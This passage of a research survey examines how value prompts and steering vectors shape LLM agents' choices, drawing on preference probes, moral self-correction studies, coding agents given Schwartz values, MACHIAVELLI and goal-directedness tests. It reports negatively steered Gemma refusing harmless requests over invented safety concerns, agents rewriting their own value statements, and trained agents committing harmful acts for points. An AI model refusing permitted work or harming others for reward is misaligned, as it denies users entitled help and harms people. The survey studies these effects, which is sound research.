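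Another experiment suggests that Gemma mostly makes its choice before it writes anything. The researchers ran a pair of tasks in one order, copied the activations at the end of the user's message, and inserted them into a run with the tasks in the opposite order. In one set of tests, this reversed Gemma's choice about 84% of the time. When the second run contained two unrelated tasks, the rate fell to 31%. The copied activations therefore seem to carry both the preferred position in the list and the preferred task. Gemma chose without writing out its reasoning, so an agent that compares caterers over many steps may decide later.

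### Preference or compliance

Under a persona prompt, the tasks the character would like are also the tasks the prompt suggests, so a vector representing what the model has been told to do could change in the same way as one representing what it favours. Behavioural tests had a similar problem, because the catering agent's orders alone didn't show whether it gave more weight to animals or to the company's wishes.

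In an appendix, Gilg and colleagues discuss whether the vector simply makes the model more obedient to its persona prompt. Their best counterevidence is that they could steer a persona against its prompt. When they added the vector to a harmless task and subtracted it from a harmful one, the evil persona chose the harmless task. If the vector only increased obedience, the persona should still have chosen the harmful task.

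They also steered the default assistant, without a persona prompt, on open-ended requests. Negative steering led Gemma to refuse harmless requests over invented safety concerns. Strong positive steering led it to refuse with the opposite attitude, turning down work as beneath it. When asked to rate its willingness from 1 to 10, Gemma answered 0 at the negative end and 12 at the positive end.

This rules out a simple setting for obedience, but the vector could still mark a particular option as the one the model is supposed to pick. Adding it to a harmless task would then mark that task as the right answer, even under the evil persona. Training the probe without a persona prompt doesn't exclude this, because the default assistant has also learned which tasks it should accept. Prompts with conflicting likes are somewhat better evidence because they don't specify how to weigh cheese against mathematics,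 but an obedient model would also have to resolve that conflict somehow. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that instruction-following, or how prominent a task is in its context, could also explain their evidence.

The release test from the catering case would show whether the scores and choices stay shifted after the model is told that either task is fine. None of the arguments in the appendix includes this test.

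Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, found signs that a value prompt does both things at once. They collected 26,334 opening messages from real chatbot conversations. For each of Schwartz's ten values, they had models respond to the messages with and without a system prompt such as "You value Stimulation", followed by a definition. Another language model sorted the responses by whether they expressed the value. The difference between the two groups' average activations gave one vector for the default expression of each value and another for its prompted expression.

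The two vectors for the same value overlapped, and steering along either made models express that value more strongly. To examine what was distinctive about the prompted vector p, the researchers removed the part that pointed in the same direction as the default vector d:

p_only = p − ((p · d) / (d · d)) · d

They found that the distinctive part of the prompted mechanism makes the model more likely to follow instructions in general. It had an effect even in translation and in jailbreaking, where a user tries to get a model to break its rules. The distinctive part of the default mechanism made the wording of responses more varied.

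For the catering agent, this suggests that a sentence about animals produces some of the same internal activity as when a model expresses concern for animals unprompted, and also makes the agent more inclined to follow instructions. But Han and colleagues tested their vectors on questionnaires, written answers and dilemmas, so we don't know how much each effect contributes when acting on the value means giving something up.

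The preference vector also has limits as a general measure. A probe trained on Gemma's default assistant predicted the evil persona's utilities only weakly, with a correlation of 0.24, though this was better than assuming that the persona shares the assistant's preferences, which would give −0.15. Gilg and colleagues also retrained Qwen to be a sadist, rather than only prompting it. Probes transferred between the default Qwen and this version with correlations of only −0.10 and 0.05. The researchers found no clear sign of a single set of preferences behind all the personas. A company that uses a probe to monitor its agent would therefore have to test the probe again after retraining the agent, and probably after a major change to the system prompt.

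### The superficial hypothesis

In 2024, moral instructions seemed to have little effect on a model's internal activity. *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) studied moral self-correction, in which a model answers, receives a general instruction to be unbiased or inoffensive, and answers again. These instructions fall somewhere between a value prompt and an order, because they appeal to a value but apply it to a specific answer. The researchers tested Mistral 7B, a small model without safety training, on questions about gender and other stereotypes and on unfinished sentences that could easily be continued offensively.

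The instructions improved the answers in all the tasks. But when Liu and colleagues used probes to measure toxicity and bias in the hidden states, they found only small changes. In the task about offensive text, on a scale from 0 to 2, the best value in the later layers was about 0.98 and the worst was 1.03. In the questions about stereotypes, the output of the attention heads became less biased over several rounds, but the output of the feed-forward layers became more biased. Liu and colleagues concluded that the model was taking a shortcut to a more acceptable answer without reducing the immorality in its hidden states, and called this the superficial hypothesis.

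They also read the revised texts and found that the model tended to add inoffensive sentences while keeping the offensive phrase. For example, it wrote that a footballer had been suspended for calling the opposing team "a bunch of cowards". When asked to revise this, it kept the phrase and added that many people had found the remark insensitive. A catering agent could similarly write a kinder memo but order the same platter. The footballer example is not clearly a failure, though, since the phrase quotes the remark that the news report is about.

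*Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) supported part of this view, finding that models could make moral decisions without being morally sensitive. But *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, over repeated rounds, moral instructions moved the hidden states towards non-toxicity and immoral instructions moved them towards toxicity.

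The strongest evidence against the hypothesis comes from Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*. They had six small models write and revise a text, then calculated how the average activation changed between versions. This change pointed in a similar direction to a vector computed separately from toxic and non-toxic texts. The match was closer than with random directions or an instruction to be more concise.

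The match alone would be weak evidence, because politer text produces different activations whatever made it polite. The researchers therefore added the average change to the models' activations while the models wrote new texts without the moral instruction. This reduced toxicity more than the instruction did in all six models. The internal change was enough to improve the behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the instruction works without a relevant change in hidden states.

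The small gap that Liu and colleagues measured is also weaker evidence than it seemed. Their measure is based on the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and the difference between 0.98 and 1.03 corresponds to a cosine change of about 0.05. If an activation is roughly perpendicular to a direction, adding a vector 6% as long in that direction changes the cosine by about 0.06. In Gemma, an edit of this size shifted choices from one task to the other. The models and directions differ, so this doesn't show that the change in Mistral had a similar effect, but it does show that a small change can matter.

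The newer results don't show that moral instructions give models moral priorities. Lee and colleagues' instructions were close to orders, such as "make this text respectful and non-toxic", and the models followed immoral instructions just as readily. When Mistral was told to rewrite an action so that it violated social norms, its average moral score fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The hidden states changed in the direction of the instruction, which we would expect whether the model was only obeying or its priorities had changed. The failure to recognise offensive phrases is a separate finding, and a change in activations doesn't refute it.

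### Representing a better action without choosing it

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that seem to have the information they need but act against it. They use the "value" of an action to mean its expected return, or how well the task is likely to go after that action, not a moral value. The agents had no value prompt.

In the first task, an agent had to reach a goal on a grid of 25 squares within 24 moves. It could see only the neighbouring squares, but its prompt listed every obstacle it had found. The value of a move depended on the length of the shortest known path to the goal after it. In the second task, an agent shopped on a simulated website and received a reward based on how well its purchase matched the instructions. To estimate the value of clicking on a product, the researchers let the model continue from that point 40 times and averaged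 the rewards.

Probes were trained to rank the available actions by value, using activations from before the model began its response. The table shows how often the probe identified the better action but the model preferred a worse one.

| Model | Grid | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 39.8% |

The reverse, where the model was right and the probe wrong, occurred in less than 2% of grid decisions and 8% to 13% of shopping decisions. Luo and colleagues call the gap value-policy dissociation. The grid probes also did well when an obstacle forced a detour, so they weren't just reading the direct distance to the goal.

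The researchers trained the probes on the correct rankings, and a probe can learn to combine information that the model never combines. The probe results therefore don't mean that the models had worked out the better action and then ignored it. The models were also small, and the researchers recorded the activations before any reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B, the only one of the three with a dedicated reasoning mode, ran with it at the lowest setting. A model that reasons at length might make better use of the same information.

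Steering along the probe's direction had weak and inconsistent effects, as it did in Qwen in the preference experiment. Luo and colleagues therefore tried a method they call Natural Value Transport. In the grid, they compared a model's activations with a square free and with the same square blocked, and learned how the activations change with the values of the moves. Adding such changes shifted the choices more reliably, especially in later layers. When a probe picked the better action and this method pushed the model towards it, Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal in 30% of grids instead of 14%. The average shopping reward of Qwen2.5-32B rose from 0.36 to 0.45.

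This is compatible with the close match between the preference vector and Gemma's choices, because the two probes predict different things. Gilg and colleagues trained their probe to predict which task the model would choose, so it would be a bad probe if it disagreed with the model's choices. Luo and colleagues trained an expected-return probe to predict which action would work best. When that probe disagrees with the model's choices, the model may be failing to use an ability.

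A similar comparison could help explain a change in the catering agent's orders. An experimenter could train one probe to predict which menu is better for animals according to the farms' records, and another to predict which menu the agent will order. Suppose the agent starts ordering humane menus after the company adds its sentence. If the first probe was already accurate without the sentence and only the second probe's scores change, the agent is probably giving more weight to information it already had. If the first probe becomes accurate only with the sentence, the prompt may have helped the agent detect how the hens live.

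## What agents build under different values

Long jobs involve hundreds of decisions that nobody has listed in advance, and a value prompt could affect any of them. To study such a job, Liang and colleagues gave programming agents different values, let each agent improve a program for a few hours, and compared both the scores and the code. The agents' instructions contained the values and described them as the agents' own.

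### The experiment

The agent was Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, Anthropic's software that lets a model write and test programs. Its job was to improve a solver, a program that produces solutions to a problem. Each run had 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes. In every session, the agent read its instructions and the log of earlier sessions, chose one change, tested it and saved the new code. It had no other memory, so early decisions affected later sessions only through the files left from earlier sessions.

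There were six tasks. In ALE-Bench, a problem from a programming contest, the solver draws a polygon that should enclose many mackerel and few sardines. In Circle Packing, it fits circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. In Entity Matching, it estimates whether two records describe the same product, and in Symbolic Regression, it looks for a formula that fits scientific data. The last two tasks are the games 2048, where equal tiles merge when they slide together, and SZ-Tetris, a difficult form of Tetris with only two kinds of piece.

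The agent could check its solver on practice data. After the run, a separate program scored the solver on data the agent had never seen, such as new games, unfamiliar products or different numbers of circles. This held-out score is the main measure of performance.

Liang and colleagues wrote a value statement of about 135 words for each of Schwartz's four higher-order types. In the openness statement, the agent values keeping several approaches alive and making bold changes. In the conservation statement, it values small, well-tested steps and proven methods. In the self-enhancement statement, it values beating the standing record. In the self-transcendence statement, it values code that others can follow and takes no more than its share of a common machine. The placebo describes a love of late-afternoon light, birdsong and the smell of rain. The no-values control is one sentence: "You do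 not have any inherent values." They ran each of the six texts ten times on each task, for 360 runs in total.

In every condition, the agent's instruction was to choose the change that most advanced its values. That instruction doesn't quite make sense for the controls, because an agent that values birdsong can't advance that value by changing a Tetris program, and an agent without values has none to advance. Comparing two opposite values avoids this problem, because the instruction makes sense for both.

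### Cliff's delta and the scores

The tasks use very different scales, from hundreds of thousands of points in ALE-Bench to about 200 cleared lines in SZ-Tetris. Liang and colleagues therefore report Cliff's delta, which depends only on which run scored higher. To calculate it, we compare every run in one group with every run in the other:

δ = (pairs the first group wins − pairs it loses) / (n₁ × n₂)

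Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs in the two groups. δ is 1 if the first group wins every pair, −1 if it loses every pair, and 0 if wins and losses balance. With ten runs in each group, there are 100 pairs. On ALE-Bench, runs given openness had a δ of 0.60 against runs given no values, so if there were no ties, the openness runs won 80 pairs and lost 20.

In *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests*, Fiel Peres gives an equivalent formula, δ = 2A − 1, where A is the probability that a random member of the first group scores higher than a random member of the second. Liang and colleagues call a δ above 0.43 large. Fiel Peres notes that not everyone accepts this threshold, and Meissel and Yao (2024) put it at 0.47 in *Using Cliff’s Delta as a Non-Parametric Effect Size Measure*.

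Because δ doesn't account for the size of a win, a group can have a positive δ and still have a lower average score. In Symbolic Regression, self-transcendence had a δ of +0.36 against no values, but its average was 2.96 compared with 3.32. Liang and colleagues therefore also tested the averages by shuffling the group labels 10,000 times and counting how often the difference in averages was at least as large as the observed one.

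The table shows δ for the final held-out scores. The last row pools all tasks after putting their scores on a common scale.

| Task | Openness against no values | Conservation against no values | Placebo against no values | Openness against conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | +0.60 | −0.64 | +0.12 | +1.00 |
| Circle Packing | +0.60 | −0.24 | −0.26 | +0.72 |
| Entity Matching | +0.28 | −0.58 | +0.26 | +0.60 |
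| Game 2048 | −0.10 | −0.46 | −0.50 | −0.02 |
| Symbolic Regression | +0.50 | +0.34 | +0.28 | +0.30 |
| SZ-Tetris | +0.38 | −0.14 | −0.16 | +0.54 |
| All tasks | +0.38 | −0.27 | −0.06 | +0.58 |

In the pooled results, an openness run beat a no-values run in about 69% of pairs and a conservation run in about 79%. The placebo made little difference overall, so extra text alone doesn't explain the gap between openness and conservation. The other two values had weaker effects, +0.08 for self-enhancement and −0.16 for self-transcendence. Liang and colleagues did not adjust their significance tests for multiple comparisons. The pooled results for openness (p < 0.001) and conservation (p = 0.003) would remain significant after such an adjustment, but the result for self-transcendence (p = 0.043) probably would not.

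The pattern does not hold in two tasks. In Game 2048, self-enhancement had the highest average, openness and conservation were nearly tied, and the placebo scored significantly lower than the no-values control. The placebo result could be chance, because the study made many comparisons, or irrelevant text may sometimes distract an agent. In Symbolic Regression, conservation had the second-highest average, after openness, and no value differed significantly from the no-values control.

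The effects are also small compared with the variation between runs. On ALE-Bench, the average score without values was 550,220. Openness raised it by 4% to 571,927, and conservation lowered it by 7% to 511,544. In every task, the gap between the best and worst single runs was much larger than the spread of the six averages. A single run with openness could therefore easily produce a worse program than one without it.

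### Differences in the code

The agents' work differed most clearly on ALE-Bench. Some solvers were column-based, building the polygon from vertical strips and adjusting where it begins and ends in each one. Others used free-cell search, which looks for any connected region of small cells, including shapes that strips can't produce. A third group chose which cells to enclose using graph cuts, which divide a network by removing the connections with the smallest total weight.

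All ten solvers built under openness used free-cell or graph-cut search, and all ten built under conservation kept column-based search. The other conditions produced a mixture. Where both approaches occurred under the same value, the free-cell and graph-cut solvers scored higher on average. This suggests that the openness statement raised the score by leading agents to replace the column method with a better one.

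In Circle Packing, the difference was less fundamental. In every condition, most solvers used similar methods to improve a given arrangement of circles. But most openness solvers also kept a population of arrangements or combined parts of several, and no conservation solver did either.

The openness solvers were also longer, averaging between 1.4 and 2.2 times the length of the no-values solvers, depending on the task. On ALE-Bench, the averages were 1,771 lines with openness, 949 without values and 395 with conservation. The openness agents ran the practice scorer on ALE-Bench about 33 times per run, compared with 50 for the conservation agents, so their longer programs didn't simply come from more testing. Across tasks, longer programs tended to score higher, with an average correlation of 0.29, but in Game 2048 the correlation was about zero. These correlations don't show that adding code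 improves a solver.

Liang and colleagues described each solver by 24 measurements, including function length, nesting depth and the variety of variable names. For each solver, they found the five most similar solvers for the same task and counted how many came from agents with the same value. With six groups of ten solvers, about 15% would share the value by chance.

| Task | Same value, after session 1 | Same value, after session 15 | After session 15, adjusted for length |
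|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 20% | 33% | 20% |
| Circle Packing | 18% | 23% | 19% |
| Entity Matching | 29% | 38% | 29% |
| Game 2048 | 21% | 24% | 23% |
| Symbolic Regression | 19% | 26% | 20% |
| SZ-Tetris | 25% | 23% | 21% |

By the end, solvers in all six tasks resembled those from agents with the same value more often than chance predicts. After the adjustment for length, this result remained significant in every task except Circle Packing, so values affected more than the amount of code. But even in Entity Matching, where the effect was strongest, most of a solver's nearest neighbours came from agents with a different value or none.

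These measurements come from a program that had no information about which value an agent had. The evidence on how the agents explored is weaker. In language models' reviews of the code and logs from the ALE-Bench and Circle Packing runs, openness agents spent a larger share of their sessions on new methods and wrote code that was somewhat harder to maintain. But agents were instructed to log what part their values played in each change, so the logs probably revealed each agent's value to the reviewing models, which may have influenced their judgement.

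### Why freedom matters

A value can affect only the decisions that the task leaves open. If the office has a contract with one caterer that offers one menu, the catering agent will order the same lunch whatever it values. Liang and colleagues tested this with a second version of Game 2048. In the original version, the agent wrote the whole solver. In the second, it had to keep a ready-made engine that searches several moves ahead, and could change only settings such as search depth and how the engine rates a position.

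The spread between the six conditions is the difference between the highest and lowest averages, divided by the standard deviation of all final scores. The spread was 1.81 with the editable solver and 0.70 with the fixed engine.

Even if the texts had no effect, the highest and lowest of six averages, each from ten runs, would typically differ by about 0.8 standard deviations by chance. The spread of 0.70 with the fixed engine is therefore no evidence that values had any effect there. The spread of 1.81 is well above what chance would produce.

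Freedom may not be the only reason. With the fixed engine, scores hardly improved from one session to the next, so there was little room for any text to make a difference. To separate the two explanations, we would need a task in which the agent can make large gains, but only by adjusting settings.

Most of the spread in the editable version came from the gap between self-enhancement, which averaged 132,455 points, and self-transcendence, which averaged 78,627. One possible reason is the line in the self-transcendence statement about taking no more than one's share of a common machine. Each solver had one second of computing time per game, and a solver that left part of it unused would probably play worse. If so, these agents gave up points to leave computing time for other users, although nobody else was using the machine. The statement also includes a preference for simple, readable rules,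 which could lower the score too. Measuring how much of the second each solver used would help to distinguish the two explanations.

### Following advice or holding a value

The experiment shows that a value statement can change an agent's choices over a long job, not only its words. It's harder to show that the agent gave weight to openness or conservation, because the statements also contain advice on how to work.

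The openness statement tells the agent to prefer "the bold transformation" to a small change, never to commit to a single line of attack, and to switch when an approach stops yielding anything new. Many programmers would give the same advice about a hard optimisation problem, where small improvements often lead to a dead end. An agent that cared only about its score could benefit from following it. The conservation statement describes a solved problem as done and tells the agent to "bank it and stop". An agent that follows this advice will explore less, whether or not it values stability.

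For the catering agent, the equivalent would be "You love variety, so compare several kinds of caterer before you order". The agent might find a better lunch this way, but the improvement would come from comparing caterers and wouldn't show that the agent loves variety.

The results for self-enhancement fit this interpretation. The self-enhancement statement instructs the agent to raise the measured score and beat the record but gives little advice on how to do so, and it had almost no effect on the pooled scores. However, the agent's task was already to get a high score, so the statement may have been redundant.

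Advice doesn't always help. Liang and colleagues had a research agent derive two further value statements, one from papers on AI in general and the other from papers on self-improving systems. Both consist largely of sensible working habits, such as building on proven foundations and checking results before trusting them, but neither led to better scores than the no-values control on ALE-Bench and Game 2048. If openness succeeded because of its advice, it must have been because of specific advice, such as continuing to pursue several approaches.

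Following their statement left the conservation agents with lower scores than agents without values. But caring in the functional sense also requires giving weight to a value when nobody mentions it, and these agents' instructions mentioned the value in every session and told them to act on it. The agents also may not have known what they were giving up, because an agent that never tries free-cell search doesn't find out how well it works.

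A better test would separate the two parts of the statement. One group of agents would read only that they delight in transformation, and another would read only the advice about methods. If the first group still abandoned column-based search, that would be better evidence that its priorities had changed.

Liang and colleagues rewrote the openness and conservation statements in three ethical styles for ALE-Bench. One gives rules, such as "You MUST take the bold transformation". Another describes the outcomes that count, and the third describes a character, who is "restless" in the openness statement and "careful" in the conservation statement.

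| Version | Openness | Conservation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 571,927 | 511,544 |
| Rules | 559,659 | 478,644 |
| Outcomes | 561,063 | 524,396 |
| Character | 566,676 | 519,751 |

All three openness versions had higher averages than the no-values control, which averaged 550,220, so the effect doesn't depend on one exact wording. The character version kept about three quarters of the original gain and the rules version less than half. This difference might suggest that the agent was not merely obeying, since we might otherwise expect a direct command to work at least as well as a description of character. But commands may also lead to worse programs on this task, because the rules version had the lowest score for conservation too, although that drop was not statistically significant. All the rewrites were also about 30 to 40 words longer than the originals. Most importantly, each rewrite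 kept the original's preferences about method, so even the character description told the agent how to work.

Claude Sonnet, a weaker model than Opus, averaged 478,869 on the ALE-Bench task with openness and 393,062 with conservation, an even wider gap than for Opus. Haiku, the smallest of the three models, had similar averages with both values, and its scores barely improved over the 15 sessions. Haiku may have ignored the statements, but it may also have tried to make bold changes and failed to get them to work, in which case the value would have affected its choices but not its score. Finding out would require looking at the changes Haiku attempted as well as its final scores. This part of the experiment also had no control without values, so it can't show whether openness helped Sonnet or conservation hurt it.

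### Agents that edit their own values

In the main experiment, the software restored the original value statement before every session. In another set of ALE-Bench runs, the agents could revise the statement and keep the revision for later sessions.

The averages of the six conditions then moved closer together, with the difference between the highest and lowest falling from about 60,400 points to about 20,400. The openness average fell from 571,927 to 557,242 and the conservation average rose from 511,544 to 536,851, both statistically significant changes. The average without values hardly changed, so the editing is unlikely to have taken much of the agents' time or effort.

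Part of this convergence could be due to chance. Conservation and openness had the most extreme averages in the first set of runs, and extreme results tend to be less extreme when an experiment is repeated. But on ALE-Bench every openness run had beaten every conservation run, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the change.

Liang and colleagues' preliminary reading of the revised statements suggests another reason. Most had become highly specific to the task, and they tended to grow to several times their original length. The agents seem to have turned a general outlook into notes on drawing better polygons. We would expect this from an agent that treats its value statement as a tool for getting a good score and rewrites it as it learns more about the problem.

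An agent that valued conservation for its own sake would have had a reason to leave the statement alone, since the statement places value on results that stand unchanged. The rise in the conservation agents' scores is therefore evidence that they hadn't taken on a firm priority. This evidence isn't decisive, because an agent can add detailed notes without giving up the value behind them, just as someone who cares about animals might write down which farms to avoid. The openness agents are harder to interpret because their statement says that nothing is ever finished, so rewriting it could be a way of following it.

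Editing also lowered the scores of the openness agents, which had started with the most successful statement. Liang and colleagues conclude from this, and from the poor results of the statements derived from research papers, that people still need to design the values. The evidence comes from one model and at most two tasks, and they did not test whether the agents' revised statements would help with other tasks.

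### Inferring values from behaviour

If a value shapes what an agent does, an observer should be able to work out the value from the agent's actions, without reading the prompt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, tested this with ValuePlanner, an agent in a simulated home. It has no assigned task and chooses for itself whether to eat, read, tidy up or play with a toy.

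Its values are seven dimensions adapted from Schwartz's theory, including achievement, hedonism and stewardship, which means looking after the home. Each persona gives every dimension a weight. The total value of a series of actions is

ΔV = w₁ΔV₁ + w₂ΔV₂ + … + w₇ΔV₇

where ΔVᵢ is how much the actions advance dimension i and wᵢ is the weight the persona gives it. These weights resemble the w in the model of the catering agent's choice, except that the experimenter sets them instead of inferring them from orders.

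The agent applies its values through a planning system as well as prompts. One call to GPT-4.1 receives the value weights and proposes goals, such as a clean table. A second call checks whether another plan would produce more total value and sends back criticism, for up to four rounds. A conventional planning program then works out the individual actions for each goal, or reports that the goal is impossible. After each goal, the system reviews the rest of the plan against the same weights. An agent with only a value prompt has no separate component that keeps comparing its plans with its values.

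In the test, people who didn't know the weights saw 16 sequences of ValuePlanner's actions and ranked the seven values by how much each seemed to matter to the agent. Each sequence received three judgements, and the rankings were clearly closer to the true ones than random rankings were. People could therefore infer the agent's values from its actions, without any explanation from the agent.

This is a stronger result than a questionnaire can provide, but the task made it easier to get. The agent had no job to do for an employer, so it only had to weigh its values against each other and against needs such as hunger and tiredness. The definitions in its prompt also link values to actions. For example, the definition of stewardship mentions a clean and organised living space, so a judge who sees the agent wipe a dirty table has a good clue that it values stewardship.

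Zhang and colleagues also compared ValuePlanner with four simpler ways of organising an agent, all given the same descriptions of the values. Here the language model GPT-5 inferred the ranking of the values from the actions. The table shows how well the inferred ranking matched the true one, where 1 is a perfect match, and GPT-5's estimate of the total value the actions produced.

| Agent | Match with the assigned values | Total value |
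|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.81 | 7.6 |
| Reflexion | 0.76 | 11.5 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 0.79 | 11.8 |
| D2A | 0.75 | 11.9 |
| ValuePlanner | 0.80 | 17.1 |

ReAct chooses one goal at a time without an overall plan. Its actions reflected its values as clearly as ValuePlanner's did, but it achieved less than half as much. Planning seems to have made the agent better at serving its values without much changing which values its actions expressed. The differences in how closely the agents' actions matched their values are small compared with the variation between scenarios. In a separate study, 13 people judged which of two action sequences from different agents served the values better, and their judgements correlated strongly with GPT-5's value scores. But people ranked the values only for ValuePlanner, so comparing the agents on this match relies on GPT-5's interpretation of their behaviour.

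Nobody has run the same blind test on the coding agents' programs. On ALE-Bench, an expert could tell solvers written under openness from those written under conservation without error by checking how they search for the polygon. Identifying the value would be much harder in SZ-Tetris, where only 23% of a solver's nearest neighbours shared its value.

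## Whether the agent's ability stays intact

Liang and colleagues' coding agents scored higher with the openness statement and lower with the conservation statement. But a lower score doesn't show that an agent has become a worse programmer. The conservation agents never tried free-cell search, and they might have written a good free-cell solver if asked.

### Three causes of a lower score

Suppose the office manager grades every lunch on its price, its punctuality and whether the bill is correct, and the grades fall after the company adds its sentence about animals. One possible cause is that the agent now pursues another goal, which the grades don't measure. For example, it buys eggs from well-kept hens, which cost more. A second is that the agent uses less of its ability, for example by comparing two caterers instead of ten, with no benefit to any animal. A third is that the ability itself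 has declined, so that the agent gets more totals wrong even when adding up the bill is its only task.

| Cause | Treatment of animals | Grades when all menus are equally humane | Bills added up on their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Improves | Recover | As accurate as before |
| Less use of ability | No change | Stay low | As accurate as before |
| Reduced ability | No change | Stay low | Less accurate |

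An experimenter can't distinguish these causes by the manager's grade alone, so she also has to measure the treatment of animals. She can then offer menus that are all equally humane. An agent that was paying extra for better treatment of animals no longer has a reason to, so its grades should recover. If they stay low, she can keep the value prompt, give the agent a single bill and tell it that only the right total counts. If the agent still makes more mistakes than one with a placebo prompt, its ability has declined.

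The causes can also occur together. An agent might pay extra for humane eggs and also add up the bill incorrectly, in which case only part of its lower grade would come from acting on the value.

### Points and harm in MACHIAVELLI

Nie and colleagues tested models trained on new values with the MACHIAVELLI text adventures, which measure both sides of such a trade-off. Pan and colleagues published this benchmark of 134 games and more than 572,000 scenes in 2023. Labels on the available actions record game points, achievements and several kinds of harmful conduct. The harm labels mark ethical violations, which are actions that break a moral rule, such as deceiving, stealing or killing. They also record how much power the player gains and how much the action reduces other characters' well-being.

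Pan and colleagues also tested an ethics prompt. They gave a GPT-4 agent the scene, a list of achievements to aim for and the possible actions, and in one version they added a statement encouraging ethical behaviour. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues repeated the test with Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023. They compared it with agents that had learned each game by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and repeats those that earn points. The table gives averages over ten games.

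| Agent | Game points | Ethical violations (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 12.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 12.8 | 103.6 |
| Llama 2 7B with the ethics prompt | 12.4 | 97.0 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162.1 |
| Trained for points with a penalty for harm | 27.7 | 105.7 |
| Trained for points, then half steered | 15.6 | 100.1 |
| Trained for points, then fully steered | 11.9 | 94.7 |

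The ethics prompt reduced violations by 6.6 and lowered Llama's score by 0.4 points. Llama played hardly better than chance with or without the prompt, so it had almost no points to lose, and we can infer little from this about how much the prompt would lower a skilled player's score. Conduct also changed unevenly, with stealing falling from 90.9 to 80.3 and spying rising from 105.1 to 112.3.

The trained agents had more points to lose. The agent trained only for points scored more than twice as many as random play and committed 62% more violations, so harmful actions often earned points. Pan and colleagues also trained an agent with a penalty, using a separate model to predict which actions were harmful and lower their estimated value as the agent learned the games. This agent scored only 2 points lower, a loss of about 7%, and eliminated about nine tenths of the extra violations.

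Mujtaba and colleagues instead steered the finished agent. They trained classifiers, models that predict whether an action involves a certain kind of harm, and mixed their output with the agent's own choice:

π(a) = (1 − α) · P_agent(a) + α · P_classifier(a)

Here π(a) is the probability of action a, and α is the influence of the classifiers, 0.5 for half steering and 1 for full steering. Half steering lowered the score by 14 points, but violations were only slightly lower than with the penalty. Most of that loss probably comes from more random play rather than from avoiding harm. When several actions are equally harmless, the classifier rates them about the same, so its half of the mixture is close to a random choice. The comparison is a little uneven, because the steering figures average over agents that each avoided a different kind of conduct, but the gap in points is large.

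A value prompt could have the same double effect on a language-model agent, but none of these results comes from a current model. The nearest recent evidence is the harvest game by Brazilek and colleagues. Models in that game gave up fuel to spare animals but still avoided the rocks, so the fuel use was not a sign of worse driving.

In games with other players, changed priorities are harder to tell apart from lost ability. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier research in which moral constraints made language models more cooperative but possibly easier for selfish agents to exploit. A cooperative agent that loses money to a selfish one may have accepted the loss or failed to foresee it. An experimenter could ask the same model to predict the opponent's next move. If its predictions are as good as they were without the moral constraints, it probably knew the risk.

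### Goal-directedness

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* provides a formula for the second cause, an agent that makes less use of its ability. It defines goal-directedness as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

R is the agent's average result, R₀ is the average result of random actions, and R_c is the best average result that an agent with the same abilities could get. GD is 1 for an agent that fully uses its abilities and 0 for one that does no better than random actions. Because the formula compares an agent's result with the best its own abilities allow, an unskilled agent can still score 1.

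In one experiment, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%. To find R_c, the researchers separately had the model estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors as large as the ones recorded and always stacks the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights.

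In this invented example, a model builds a tower from two of three blocks, which measure 6, 8 and 10 cm. The possible towers are 14, 16 and 18 cm high, so random choices average 16 cm. Suppose the model estimates heights well enough to find the best pair 90% of the time and otherwise builds the 16 cm tower. Then R_c is 17.8. If it actually finds the best pair only 60% of the time, R is 17.2 and GD is 1.2 / 1.8, or 0.67. Now suppose a value prompt lowers its average tower height to 16.8 cm.

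| Situation | R_c | R | GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the value prompt | 17.8 | 17.2 | 0.67 |
| With it, estimates as good as before | 17.8 | 16.8 | 0.44 |
| With it, estimates worse | 17.2 | 16.8 | 0.67 |

The tower is equally low in the middle and bottom rows. In the middle row, the model has kept its skill but uses less of it, while in the bottom row it has lost skill but still uses the same share of what is left.

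The experiments tested eight models from 2025 or earlier. All of them measured blocks less often when measuring was part of a larger task than when they only had to estimate a height. The length of the text they had to process didn't explain the drop. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without them. Skill and goal-directedness also didn't always go together. GPT-4o was almost perfect at carrying out a given building plan, but no better than the other models when it also had to devise the plan.

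The researchers then tried to change Gemini 2.0 Flash's goal-directedness on the tower task through the system prompt. One prompt told the model to "really go for it", and another said "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". The encouragement improved the towers and the discouragement made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed far below what its measured ability allowed. The results show that a few words can change how much of its ability a model uses. But these prompts concern effort rather than a value such as thrift or animal welfare, so the results don't show that a value prompt has the same effect.

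GD covers only the goal in the prompt, so it can't distinguish an agent that fails to use its ability from one that holds back to serve another aim. The researchers note that training may have given models other aims, such as short answers or quick completion, that conflict with careful measuring. A prompt to be thrifty would raise the same problem, since an agent that takes fewer measurements when each one costs money may be saving money on purpose. Making the measurements free removes that reason, so an agent that still measures each block only once is probably neglecting the task.

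The method also assumes that models use their full ability in the short subtasks. If a value prompt makes an agent careless in the subtasks too, R_c falls and the carelessness looks like lost ability. The experimenter should therefore also tell the agent that only accuracy counts.

### Irrelevant details and expert roles

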